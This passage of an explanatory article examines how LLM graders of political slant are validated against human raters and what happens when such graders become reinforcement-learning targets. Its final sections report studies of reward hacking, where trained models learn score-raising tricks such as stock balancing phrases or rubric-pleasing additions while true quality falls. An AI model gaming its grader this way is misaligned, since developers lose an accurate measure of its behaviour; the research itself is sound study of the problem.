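The check doesn't validate the shifts, which are the study's main result, because the volunteers didn't rate any baseline answers. It also can't confirm the size of a 7- or 9-point shift, since the correlation would be the same if the graders exaggerated every lean by half.

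The volunteers and the graders also answered slightly different questions. The graders' rubric reserved the ends of the scale for answers that explicitly put left-leaning or right-leaning values first. The volunteers judged which side of American politics the text leaned towards, and how strongly. They came from a laboratory in Taiwan, and the study doesn't report their own politics, so their ratings can't show how American partisans would perceive the answers.

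A small extension would test whether people and graders agree on shifts. People would rate the baseline and later answers to the same dilemma, mixed with other answers so they couldn't tell which was which. The researchers could then compare the change in people's scores with the change in the graders' scores. They would probably need more than three raters, because differences between scores are noisier than the scores themselves.

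### Different identities

Party identity affects how people perceive slant, as the hostile media effect shows. An LLM grader may have learned to judge texts more like one group than another, in which case its apparent accuracy depends on who the human raters are. Suppose Democrats give a model's answers an average of −1 and Republicans give them −5. A grader that scores them at −1.5 is 0.5 points from the Democrats but 3.5 points from the Republicans. Recruiting more Republicans would make the grader look less accurate, even though its scores stayed the same.

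For other kinds of judgement, group differences seem to matter less. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three LLMs with people who had labelled online comments and emails as toxic, offensive or polite, to test whether the models agreed more with people of a particular gender, race or level of education. The differences were small, and their direction varied. For example, the models agreed more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters in one of the toxicity datasets. The level of disagreement among raters about a text predicted whether a model would agree with any one of them far better than that rater's gender, race or education did.

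Brown and colleagues had no data on party affiliation, the identity most likely to matter for political slant. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) recorded the politics of people who labelled social media posts about US elections. People further to the right were more likely to label posts as hate speech, but the correlation was only about 0.14. The link between party and the "conspiracy" label was also weak.

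Raters' party made little difference in a study of harmful posts, but surveys about slant find large party gaps. These findings are compatible because party loyalty has more opportunity to influence a judgement about whether an answer is fair to one's own side than a judgement about whether a post is hate speech. A developer who measures perceived slant should therefore report the gap between the grader and each party's raters.

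The grader's score may also depend on the names in a text. A sentence about tax could get a different score depending on which party's senator it is attributed to. To test this, a researcher can replace names with neutral labels and have the grader score the text again. *Poli-Bias* did this for answers about international conflicts, and hiding the countries' names changed the scores of its two LLM graders only slightly. That test covered only country names, so American party names need their own. Hiding names can also remove information needed for fair grading, such as which side carried out an attack.

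### Ambiguous texts and unclear rubrics

Sometimes the grader and the people disagree because the text or the rubric allows more than one reasonable answer. For example, the two graders in Timoneda's audit disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus on climate change counts as taking a position, and people could easily disagree about this too.

The most extensive evidence comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), which repeated classification tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes or uses moral rhetoric. For each task, 13 LLMs and three human coders labelled the same 100 texts using the same instructions, called a codebook. The coders were the three authors, all PhD students trained in political science. They worked independently and didn't discuss difficult texts,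 so that they had no information the models lacked.

Agreement among the human coders varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02, about chance level, for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches. One difficulty with the speeches was deciding whether conventional thanks and praise count as emotive. Because the coders disagreed with each other on that task, no grader could consistently match them.

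The models agreed more with the coders on tasks where the coders agreed more with each other. In the seven tasks on which the coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, which is old and small, had an alpha with the coders between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven tasks, the coders' average was 0.28, and the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

Nakamura and colleagues then compared the models with one human coder, separating the texts on which the other two coders agreed from those on which they disagreed. In the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the first coder on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed, but only 66% of the texts where they disagreed. In the tasks with lower agreement, the figures were 81% and 65%.

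Some of that fall is unavoidable. If a text divides people evenly, a grader can match only half of them, whichever label it chooses. Brown and colleagues made this point about their own results. The disagreement *between models* is therefore better evidence, since nothing forces models to disagree about the texts that divide people. Nakamura and colleagues measured it with

Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p)

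where p is the share of models that choose one of the two labels. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly split. In the tasks with higher agreement, it averaged 0.075 on texts about which all three coders agreed and 0.250 on texts that divided them. In the tasks with lower agreement, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. An impurity of about 0.25 means that roughly two of the 13 models dissented.

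Even specialists disagreed more often about the texts that the models disagreed on. On two of the tasks, climate security and fiscal policy, five specialists labelled texts on which the models had agreed most and least. They agreed with each other 93% of the time when the models had agreed most, but only 60% of the time when the models had agreed least.

### What a clearer rubric changes

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether a clearer codebook reduces disagreement on one task, deciding whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. They clarified the definitions, listed what to include and exclude, and explained how to handle mixed cases. The coders and models then labelled the same texts again. The coders' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, with several reaching between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B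 and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

The new codebook may explain only part of the human improvement. The coders had helped to write it and had seen the texts before, so they may have shared an understanding that the written instructions didn't fully convey. Among crowd workers, who provide a more independent check, those who used the new codebook disagreed less with each other than those who used the old one (Gini impurity fell by 0.13). Their agreement with the three coders rose only slightly, and the rise could have been chance. The clearer rules probably helped, but rewriting a rubric probably won't improve agreement as much for other people.

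The researchers also recruited 165 American crowd workers and gave each of them 20 texts from one task. The models had agreed most on half of these texts and least on the other half. The crowd workers also disagreed more about the texts that divided the models, with an average impurity of 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the others. In 11 of the 14 tasks, the models agreed with the three coders more than the crowd workers did. The models' average alpha with the coders was 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the crowd workers. Both figures are low partly because the sample deliberately included many difficult texts.

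This makes the models better substitutes than crowd workers for political science PhD students who follow a codebook. It doesn't show that they are also better substitutes for ordinary users in judging how slanted an answer seems, because none of the 14 tasks measured that. A crowd worker who perceives slant where a PhD student doesn't may be reporting that perception accurately, and closer agreement with the PhD students may not mean better judgement.

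### Ambiguity can still favour one side

Nakamura and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't automatically treat a model's disagreement with people as the model's error. Their evidence supports this, but ambiguity explains only where disagreements occur, not their direction. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are ambiguous, and people label 15 of those as left-leaning and 15 as not. A grader that labels all 30 as left-leaning will disagree with people only on ambiguous answers, yet it will count 15 more answers as left-leaning than people do. A developer should therefore check whether the grader's disagreements with people mostly go one way.

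Retraining can also change how many answers are ambiguous. If more of the new answers are hard to classify because they hedge, a grader that tends to label doubtful cases as left-leaning will produce a false shift to the left.

When some answers remain ambiguous even under a clearer rubric, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range. Its lower bound is the share of left-leaning answers if none of the ambiguous ones lean left, and its upper bound is the share if all of them do. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are ambiguous both before and after retraining, while the share that clearly leans left falls from 40% to 25%. The total left-leaning share was then 40–50% before retraining and 25–35% after, so it must have fallen, by between 5 and 25 percentage points. If 30% of the answers had been ambiguous both times, the ranges would be 40–70% and 25–55%, and the share could have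 fallen by as much as 45 points or risen by as much as 15.

To save labour, the researchers suggest using disagreement between several LLMs to find answers that are likely to be ambiguous, and having people check a random sample to correct the estimate. Disagreement between models alone would miss ambiguous answers that they all grade the same way, which could make the range too narrow. The random sample corrects for this on average, because people can mark those answers as ambiguous.

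## What agreement shows when there is no ground truth

Without a ground truth, developers often defend their measurements by showing that the scorers agree. If two LLM graders agree with each other more than two people do, it is tempting to conclude that the graders are better at judging bias. The inference runs as follows:

1. Graders agree with each other more than people do.
2. Scorers who agree more make fewer mistakes.
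3. The graders are scoring the property that the developer wants to measure.
4. Therefore, the graders' scores are closer to the truth than people's scores.

In another version, a grader agrees with people more closely than they agree with one another, and so seems better than any of them.

Anthropic reported 92% agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders, compared with 85% between human raters. It claimed only that the model graders were more consistent. The figures couldn't have shown that they were more accurate, and Anthropic didn't claim that.

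### What 92% agreement is worth

Anthropic also published a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 for the two graders. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement that chance alone would have produced:

Aₑ = (Aₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.92 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.82

Suppose two graders grade the same 100 pairs of essays and each fails 10 of them. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree on 82 pairs. If both pass 86 pairs, both fail 6, and they split on the other 8, they agree 92% of the time. But when one grader fails a pair, the other fails it only 60% of the time. A model loses points only when a pair fails, so the 60% is more relevant to its score than the 92%.

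The company acknowledges that most pairs pass, and argues that the agreement rate between human raters is a better benchmark than any absolute value. That is reasonable if the human raters judged a similar mix of good and bad pairs, but the company published no kappa for them. Their 85% agreement would give the same kappa as the graders', 0.55, if they passed about 79% of the pairs they judged, so their actual kappa could be higher or lower than the graders'.

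### When graders make the same mistakes

Even if the graders are more consistent, their agreement indicates their accuracy only if they make mistakes independently. In the table below, the agreement rates match Anthropic's figures, but the accuracy rates are invented.

| Scorers | Each is right | Both are wrong | They agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two graders with independent mistakes | 96% | 0.2% | 92% |
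| Two graders with mostly shared mistakes | 80% | 16% | 92% |
| Two people with independent mistakes | 92% | 0.6% | 85% |

The graders could be more accurate than the people or much less accurate, and the agreement could still be 92%. Testing more essays wouldn't show which is true, because it would only measure the 92% more precisely. A majority vote among several people would remove most of their mistakes, but no vote among the graders can remove the 16% that they share.

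Models are likely to share mistakes because they are trained on overlapping text. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both made by Anthropic, had a kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Similar training could explain the difference, but so could the scoring method, because Anthropic used token probabilities for both Claude models and written answers for GPT-5.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a similar pattern in models from different companies. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccines, choosing from 20 themes. The researchers compared labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a labeller finds more of the reference labels and adds fewer others. The models' average F1 was 0.62 against each other, but only 0.47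 (GPT-4) and 0.44 (Llama) against the majority vote of five crowd workers. This shows that two models can agree on a reading of a text that people don't share. It doesn't prove that the models were wrong, because the crowd's labels were noisy too.

Graders can also agree while measuring the wrong property. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) separates mistakes in applying a definition from the choice of definition, and points out that the same document can have different correct labels under different definitions. Two graders might agree perfectly that an answer takes no position on rent control, but that doesn't show whether tenants and landlords would both find it fair, which may be what the developer wanted to know.

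### Why a copy of the consensus beats every rater

The version of the inference that compares a grader with people has a different weakness. Suppose each person's rating of an answer is the panel's consensus c plus that person's own random noise e:

x = c + e

Suppose also that c and e both have a variance of 1, and that different people's noise is independent. The only thing two people's ratings have in common is c, so their correlation is

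r(person, person) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Now add a grader that reproduces the consensus exactly, with no noise. Its correlation with any one person is

r(grader, person) = 1 / √(1 × 2) ≈ 0.71

The grader agrees with each person more than the people agree with each other, because comparing the grader with a person involves one noise term instead of two. The calculation doesn't include the truth, so a grader that overlooks the best argument against rent control still gets 0.71 if everyone on the panel overlooks it too.

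A more accurate grader could even agree less with the raters. Suppose the consensus correlates with the truth at 0.71. A grader that always gave the true score would correlate with each person at only 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. It would look no better than an ordinary rater, and worse than the grader that copied the panel's mistakes.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer wants to measure. If the aim is to find out how slanted Americans, on average, think an answer is, their consensus is the right target, and a grader that reproduces it with less noise is an improvement on a single rater. But if the aim is to measure even-handedness, the consensus can be wrong, because one essay can contain less evidence than the other without the panel noticing.

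Claims that models label political text better than people go back to 2023. In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT matched reference labels more often than crowd workers did. People had also written the reference labels, so the result showed that ChatGPT agreed with one group of people more often than another group did. Törnberg's study of the same year used a firmer reference, the party of American politicians, which is a matter of record. GPT-4 guessed the party from the politicians' tweets more accurately than experts or crowd workers did. This was evidence that GPT-4 could guess parties accurately, but not that it could judge fairness, and both models are now long obsolete.

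### The best case for agreement as evidence

Nakamura and colleagues defend agreement as evidence, though not proof, of accuracy. Social scientists can rarely observe the thing they want to measure directly, so they gather evidence that their measure captures it. If models agree with careful people about as well as those people agree with each other, and both struggle with the same texts, then the models have probably picked up much of the same meaning. A grader that guessed or reacted only to a text's length would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

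This is a good argument against dismissing graders whenever they differ from people, but it is weakest where nobody disagrees. A blind spot that people and models share produces confident agreement, so looking for difficult texts won't reveal it.

Agreement is also more convincing when the scorers are likely to make different mistakes, so agreement between Democrats and Republicans about the direction of a chatbot's slant is stronger evidence than agreement between two graders with similar training.

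### Testing whether a grader can replace a rater

A raw agreement figure doesn't show how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a formal test that needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 labelled items. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares both that person and the grader with the remaining people.

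Suppose three people label an answer "left", "left" and "neutral", and the grader labels it "left". If we set aside the third person, the grader matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the grader wins. If we set aside the first person instead, the grader and that person each match one of the other two, so they tie, and the tie counts for both.

Over all the answers, let G be the share on which the grader did at least as well as the person set aside, and let H be the share on which that person did at least as well as the grader. The grader beats that person if a significance test supports

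G > H − ε

The allowance ε reflects the grader's lower cost. The researchers suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The grader passes if, after a correction for multiple tests, it beats at least half of the people.

Passing doesn't mean the grader is better than the expert. If G is 80% and H is 90%, the expert matched the others more closely than the grader did. The grader can still win, because 80% is more than 70%, which is H minus the 20-point allowance. Calderon and colleagues say that testing whether a model outperforms people requires correct answers to compare both with, and an allowance (ε) of zero.

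They also proved that the best possible grader under this test always gives the majority label, or the mean when the scores are numbers. Setting aside a person who disagrees with the majority removes one supporter from the minority label and none from the majority label, so a grader that follows the majority never does worse than that person. The proof does not depend on the majority being right.

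A grader can also agree with people simply because most items have the same label. In one set of ratings, people gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a weak model that also gave mostly top scores, passed the test on this property, and so would a grader that gave every summary the top score. A proposed correction gives more weight to items with rarer labels. Tests of even-handedness need this correction, because a grader that judged every pair of essays even-handed would agree with people on most of them.

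A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), drops the requirement that the same people label every item, so it suits large surveys in which each person rates only a few answers. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the grader's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the grader passes if disagreement (one minus alpha) rises by less than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. For example, if alpha is 0.60 among people alone, it may fall to about 0.56 with the grader included.

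Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model raised the panel's agreement. No model passed on a dataset about persuasion, where people's alpha was 0.31 and replacing one person with a model lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18. Anthropic's grader compares the persuasiveness of political essays, among other qualities, so this failure is a reason to test that part of the rubric separately.

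In one image dataset with independent correct labels, people were right 94% of the time on average. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, but it can't show what happens when most people are wrong in the same way. Omar and colleagues say that every test relying on human labels is limited by biases that people and the model share, although their test rarely passed a bad model in their one simulation of such a bias.

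The test can also favor the majority view on a political panel. In simulations with two groups of people who saw things differently, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while a model that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the panel. A mostly Democratic panel could therefore approve a grader that perceives slant as Democrats do. The researchers suggest running the test within each group, or using a stricter version that fails a model for making a panel much more consistent, since that would hide real differences between people. A developer who measures perceived slant should use one of these versions.

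### If people are not the gold standard

Both tests treat people's shared judgement as the target. In *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard* (2026), Bisbee and Spirling question the assumption that human labels are free of error. *AI and Research Methods* (2026) argues that human labels become a less secure standard as models match or exceed people on some tasks, and that researchers therefore need to pay more attention to whether a measure captures the right concept and whether results survive changes in method.

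Even if neither people nor graders are always right, a researcher can still work out how wrong a grader would have to be to overturn a result. Bisbee and Spirling's paper is part of this tradition of sensitivity analysis. In an earlier talk, *No Big Deal* (2025), they applied general corrections for mislabelling to LLM labels and asked whether the corrections could make up for using weaker models.

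A standard correction for labels with two categories shows how this works. Let p be the true share of left-leaning answers. The grader labels a share h of those answers as left-leaning, and wrongly gives the same label to a share f of the others. The share it reports is

q = p × h + (1 − p) × f

so the true share is

p = (q − f) / (h − f)

Suppose a grader labels 40% of a model's answers as left-leaning before retraining and 30% afterwards. If h is 0.9 and f is 0.1 both times, the true share fell from 37.5% to 25%, which is more than the 10-point drop in the grader's labels. But suppose the new answers are more hedged, and the grader correctly labels only 70% of the left-leaning ones, so h falls to 0.7. The true share afterwards is then 33%, a drop of only about 4 points. If h falls to about 0.63, the true share did not change.

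The developer may not know h exactly, but can judge whether a fall from 0.9 to 0.63 is plausible. That is easier than proving the grader correct, and it supports a more honest claim, such as "the answers moved right unless the grader now misses more than a third of left-leaning answers". The method assumes that each answer has a true label, but an answer has no true label for perceived slant until the developer decides whose perception counts.

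### Labels made with AI help

Some developers try to combine the strengths of LLM graders and human raters by asking people to review a grader's labels. This can be a reasonable way to produce labels, but the reviewed labels are a poor test of the grader.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. Some labelled the conversation excerpts on their own, and others first saw labels suggested by a model. A label counted as a reference label if at least three out of five workers chose it. When workers labelled on their own, their labels included 40% of those that GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, their labels included 81–87% of them, depending on how they were displayed.

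GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which people said they had based a vaccination decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. They also felt more confident, although they worked no faster and did no better on questions testing their understanding. Experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but the study didn't test that.

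Suggestions can sway judgements of political lean as well. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, centre or right, then showed them GPT-4's label and its reasons. People became more confident whether or not GPT-4's label matched the rating of the publisher. The odds of changing their answer were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one.

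If people see the grader's labels before giving their own, a rise in agreement may show only that they have accepted its suggestions. The same applies to agreement between people, because the labels of five workers who read the same suggestion are no longer independent. The remedy is to collect people's labels before they see the grader's, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Texts of known origin

Researchers can sometimes build a partial ground truth into the test, for example by including texts whose source is known, such as speeches by Republican and Democratic legislators. A grader that can't tell which party most of the speeches came from is unlikely to detect a subtle lean in a chatbot's answers.

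As with outlet ratings of news articles, a text's source isn't the same as its lean. The grader may also recognise the source instead of reading the text. Wang and colleagues tried one prompt that listed news organisations by their usual lean and another that told the model to consider the organisation if the article mentioned it. These prompts may improve the match with publisher ratings, but they don't help with anonymous answers from a chatbot. A better test removes names and other clues to the source.

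Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, proposes a check that needs no outside labels. A model tries to reconstruct a passage from its labels alone. If the reconstruction keeps the original meaning, the labels carried information about the text. To avoid circular reasoning, Hansen sets conditions that the model must meet first. The check could show that a grader's labels for political lean are informative, but a grader that places every answer two points too far left could still pass.

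### Shifts planted on purpose

A planted shift is more useful for measuring change. The researcher takes a set of answers and edits each one in a known direction, for example by removing its best argument for a higher minimum wage. A good grader should place the edited answers further right than the originals. The researcher also edits a second set by a similar amount but with no political effect, for example by removing a repeated sentence, and the grader should find no shift there.

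The edits need to be subtle. If a researcher replaces a quarter of the answers with openly conservative ones, any grader that can recognise such answers will detect the shift. Passing that test is weak evidence that the grader would notice a missing argument. Planted edits also establish only the direction of a shift, not its size, because nobody knows how many points one argument about wages should change the score.

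A researcher can also deliberately shift the model itself by training it on political text. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues did something close to this with four small open models in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025). For each of four tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, they fine-tuned one copy of each model on a political dataset and another on a neutral one. They then gave all the versions the Political Compass Test with different prompts and settings, and collected 2,693 completed tests.

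Neutral data produced a statistically significant change in score in 26 of 32 cases (four models, four tasks and two axes), and political data did so in 24. Kamal and colleagues consider this a reason to doubt the test, since people don't change their political views after reading mathematical formulae.

The result could mean that the test failed, that the training failed, or both. The effect of neutral data is the better evidence against the test. Training a model to summarise neutral text may change how it chooses between "agree" and "strongly agree", and the test scores that choice as a political position. But the neutral training may really have changed the models' political answers, for instance by making them hedge less. The study can't rule this out because it used only quizzes.

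Finding no extra effect from political data is weaker evidence. The study compared political with neutral text, not left-wing with right-wing text, so there was no known direction in which the scores should move. A model can also learn to summarise political articles without adopting their views. Counting significant changes also leaves out their size. When Gemma learned a classification task, the political data clearly changed its social score, while the neutral data had at most a marginal effect.

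A sharper experiment would train one copy of a model on left-wing answers and another on right-wing answers to the same questions, matched for length and format. The measure would be

D = (score after right-wing training) − (score after left-wing training)

Changes from the training process itself would mostly cancel, and D should be positive. People from both parties would also compare the two copies' ordinary answers without knowing which was which. If they saw a clear difference but D was near zero, the test would have failed. If they saw no difference and D was near zero, the training probably failed.

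### Predicting how readers react

For perceived slant, readers' reactions are the closest thing to a ground truth. A developer can have the grader score a set of answers, then ask new readers who haven't seen the scores how slanted those answers seem. The grader does well if its scores predict the readers' ratings. The simulated Republicans in the study of softened headlines failed a test of this kind.

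The comparison should use the average of a large panel, since even a perfect grader can't predict one person's noise. It also helps to know how well a few people would have done. In the earlier example, where consensus and noise have equal variance, the average of k people correlates with the consensus at

r = √(k / (k + 1))

The figure is 0.71 for one rater, 0.82 for two, 0.91 for five and 0.95 for nine, so a grader that reaches 0.82 does about as well as two raters. That may be good value for a grader that costs almost nothing to run, but it doesn't justify replacing a panel of nine.

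The developer should calculate this separately for each party's readers, and for both their ratings and changes in those ratings. A grader might be worth five raters from one party and fewer than one from the other.

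## When the measure is also the training target

A grader that predicts readers' ratings well may stop doing so once a developer trains a model to raise that grader's scores. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request, a grader scores them, and training uses the scores as rewards, making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This reinforces anything that raises the score, including features unrelated to the quality the developer cares about.

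*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a grader's score into three parts:

score = true quality + grader's biases + noise

Suppose a grader gives an extra half point to any answer that ends with "reasonable people disagree". Few answers end that way before training, so the bonus hardly affects the mean score. But a model can learn to add that sentence much more easily than it can learn to make the best argument for school vouchers, so after training it may well add the sentence to every answer. The mean score would then rise by about half a point, even though the rest of each answer was as slanted as before.

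Checking the grader against human raters before training doesn't rule this out, because the check only establishes that they agree about ordinary answers. Training produces a different kind of answer, selected for a high score from that particular grader.

Even errors with no pattern inflate an optimised score, because some answers score well by luck. In the simplest case, where quality and the grader's error are independent and follow a normal distribution, selecting high-scoring answers gives

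expected gain in quality = gain in score × V(quality) / [V(quality) + V(error)]

where V is the variance among the answers. If the two variances are equal, a gain of 2 points in the score is worth 1 point of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and then found that real training can do worse.

### From Goodhart's law to rubric graders

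Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". To study it in language models, Gao and colleagues needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people. They used a large reward model (a model that scores answers) in place of people and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold standard". Smaller reward models learned to imitate it, and the researchers optimised a language model against these imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When they selected the best of many answers, the gain in the gold score followed

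R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the imitation. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β.

Under the simple noise formula, quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score, so something else must explain the fall in quality. For example, optimisation may reach unusual answers that the imitation scores inaccurately. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" only for this stage, when quality falls as reward rises. The score can mislead a developer well before then, because it can overstate a real improvement.

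The same thing happens with LLM graders that apply a rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate set of medical questions, graded by both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak.

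Yang and colleagues look for scores that move in opposite directions, which a fixed bias in either grader can't cause. They don't interpret the size of the gap, since a stricter grader would produce one anyway. They acknowledge that a change in Claude's errors during training could cause the opposite movement, but the model's answers had also become more uniform and template-like. To reduce the problem, they reward a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. With about half the criteria removed, the fall on science questions shrank only from 21.5 points to 16.4.

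### A better grader can't repair a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the answers with the same rubrics.

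At each checkpoint, the researchers examined the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as satisfied. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. When GPT-OSS-120B was the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, so a better grader prevented most of these mistakes.

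Training with GPT-OSS-120B didn't fix the rubric. When the three stronger models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

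The rubric-free verdicts also came from LLMs, so they aren't ground truth. But the same models gave both sets of verdicts, so the rubric is the likely reason they differ. Rubrics for political bias tend to have the opposite emphasis. They mostly list faults to avoid, and a model can avoid most of those by saying very little.

### Political Consistency Training

Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety designed a training method with this danger in mind. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, they trained Qwen3-14B to treat matching political subjects alike. Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The model receives the same request about each subject in a pair, for instance to argue that it is good. GPT-5.5 then grades the answers on two measures:

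- **Sentiment Consistency** compares the two answers. The grader gives the pair 0 for no bias, 1 for slight bias or 2 for frequent or overt bias, guided by a taxonomy of 38 manipulation techniques, such as hedging only one side's claims.
- **Helpfulness Consistency** scores each answer separately from 0 to 2. An answer loses points for refusing, moralising, hedging heavily or giving no specific evidence.

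The researchers convert the averages to percentages, with 100% as the best result. The second measure's name is misleading because it doesn't compare the two sides. A model that was fully helpful about left-wing subjects and useless about right-wing ones would score 50%, the same as a model that was half helpful about both. This matters less near the top of the scale, because a model that averages 95% can differ by at most 10 points in how helpful it is to each side.

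Measuring both sentiment and helpfulness is meant to expose two shortcuts. A model that hedges everything treats both subjects alike but is unhelpful. The old Claude 3 Opus came close to this, scoring 48.6% for sentiment and 24.4% for helpfulness. A model can also be helpful by echoing the assumptions in each request, but Phan and colleagues consider each of those answers manipulative and expect such a model to score badly on sentiment.

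The training used about 1,000 prompts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. Half the prompts asked how good or bad something is, such as a policy or a politician. For these, the reward ranged from −4 for gibberish to +2 for a well-evidenced answer that also showed awareness of strong objections. A refusal received −2.

The other half had the form "Tell me about" a topic. Gemini had written two anchor responses for each, one with a covert left-wing spin and one with a covert right-wing spin. It placed each new answer on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor), with 3 as the balanced midpoint. It also scored the answer's substance from 0 to 2. The reward was

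reward = points for balance × points for substance

which gives these values:

| Position between the anchors | Empty or broken (0 points) | Sits on the fence (1 point) | Reaches a real conclusion (3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: 3 (4 points) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted: 2 or 4 (2 points) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted: 1 or 5 (1 point) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the two scores discourages hedging. A balanced answer that reaches no conclusion scores 4, less than the 6 for a somewhat slanted answer that reaches one.

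The barrier against echoing is weaker. The "Tell me about" prompts contain no opinion to echo, and on prompts that do take a side, the model is rewarded for arguing that side. The main deterrent there is one extra point for a measured tone and awareness of objections. The test may also miss echoing, because its instructions give the best score to pairs treated symmetrically, so equally gushing essays about Obama and Reagan could pass. On requests to argue a side, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% for sentiment and 99.5% for helpfulness, which at least shows that a model can comply wholeheartedly and still get a high sentiment score.

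Training raised Qwen3-14B's Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, averaged 47.4% and 87.6% over all requests. A Sentiment Consistency of 61.5% corresponds to an average of about 0.8 on the grader's 0 to 2 scale for bias, so a typical pair of answers still showed close to slight bias.

### What separates a test from the training

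How much these gains prove depends on how the test differs from the training. A developer can change five things between training and testing, and each can reveal a different failure.

| New in the test | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Habits tied to the training questions | A trick that raises the score on any question |
| Grader | Features that only the training grader rewards | Mistakes that both graders make |
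| Rubric | Faults that the training rubric leaves out | A narrow idea of bias that both rubrics share |
| Construct (the property measured) | Progress on one kind of bias that doesn't extend to another | Blind spots common to LLMs, if one does the grading |
| Human readers | Answers that satisfy LLM graders but still seem slanted to people | Faults that readers don't notice, such as a missing argument |

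A test can change several of these at once. For example, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes regrading a trained system's answers with two models that hadn't supplied the reward and didn't see the training rubric. Using human readers doesn't remove every overlap either, because readers who apply the training rubric will miss whatever it leaves out.

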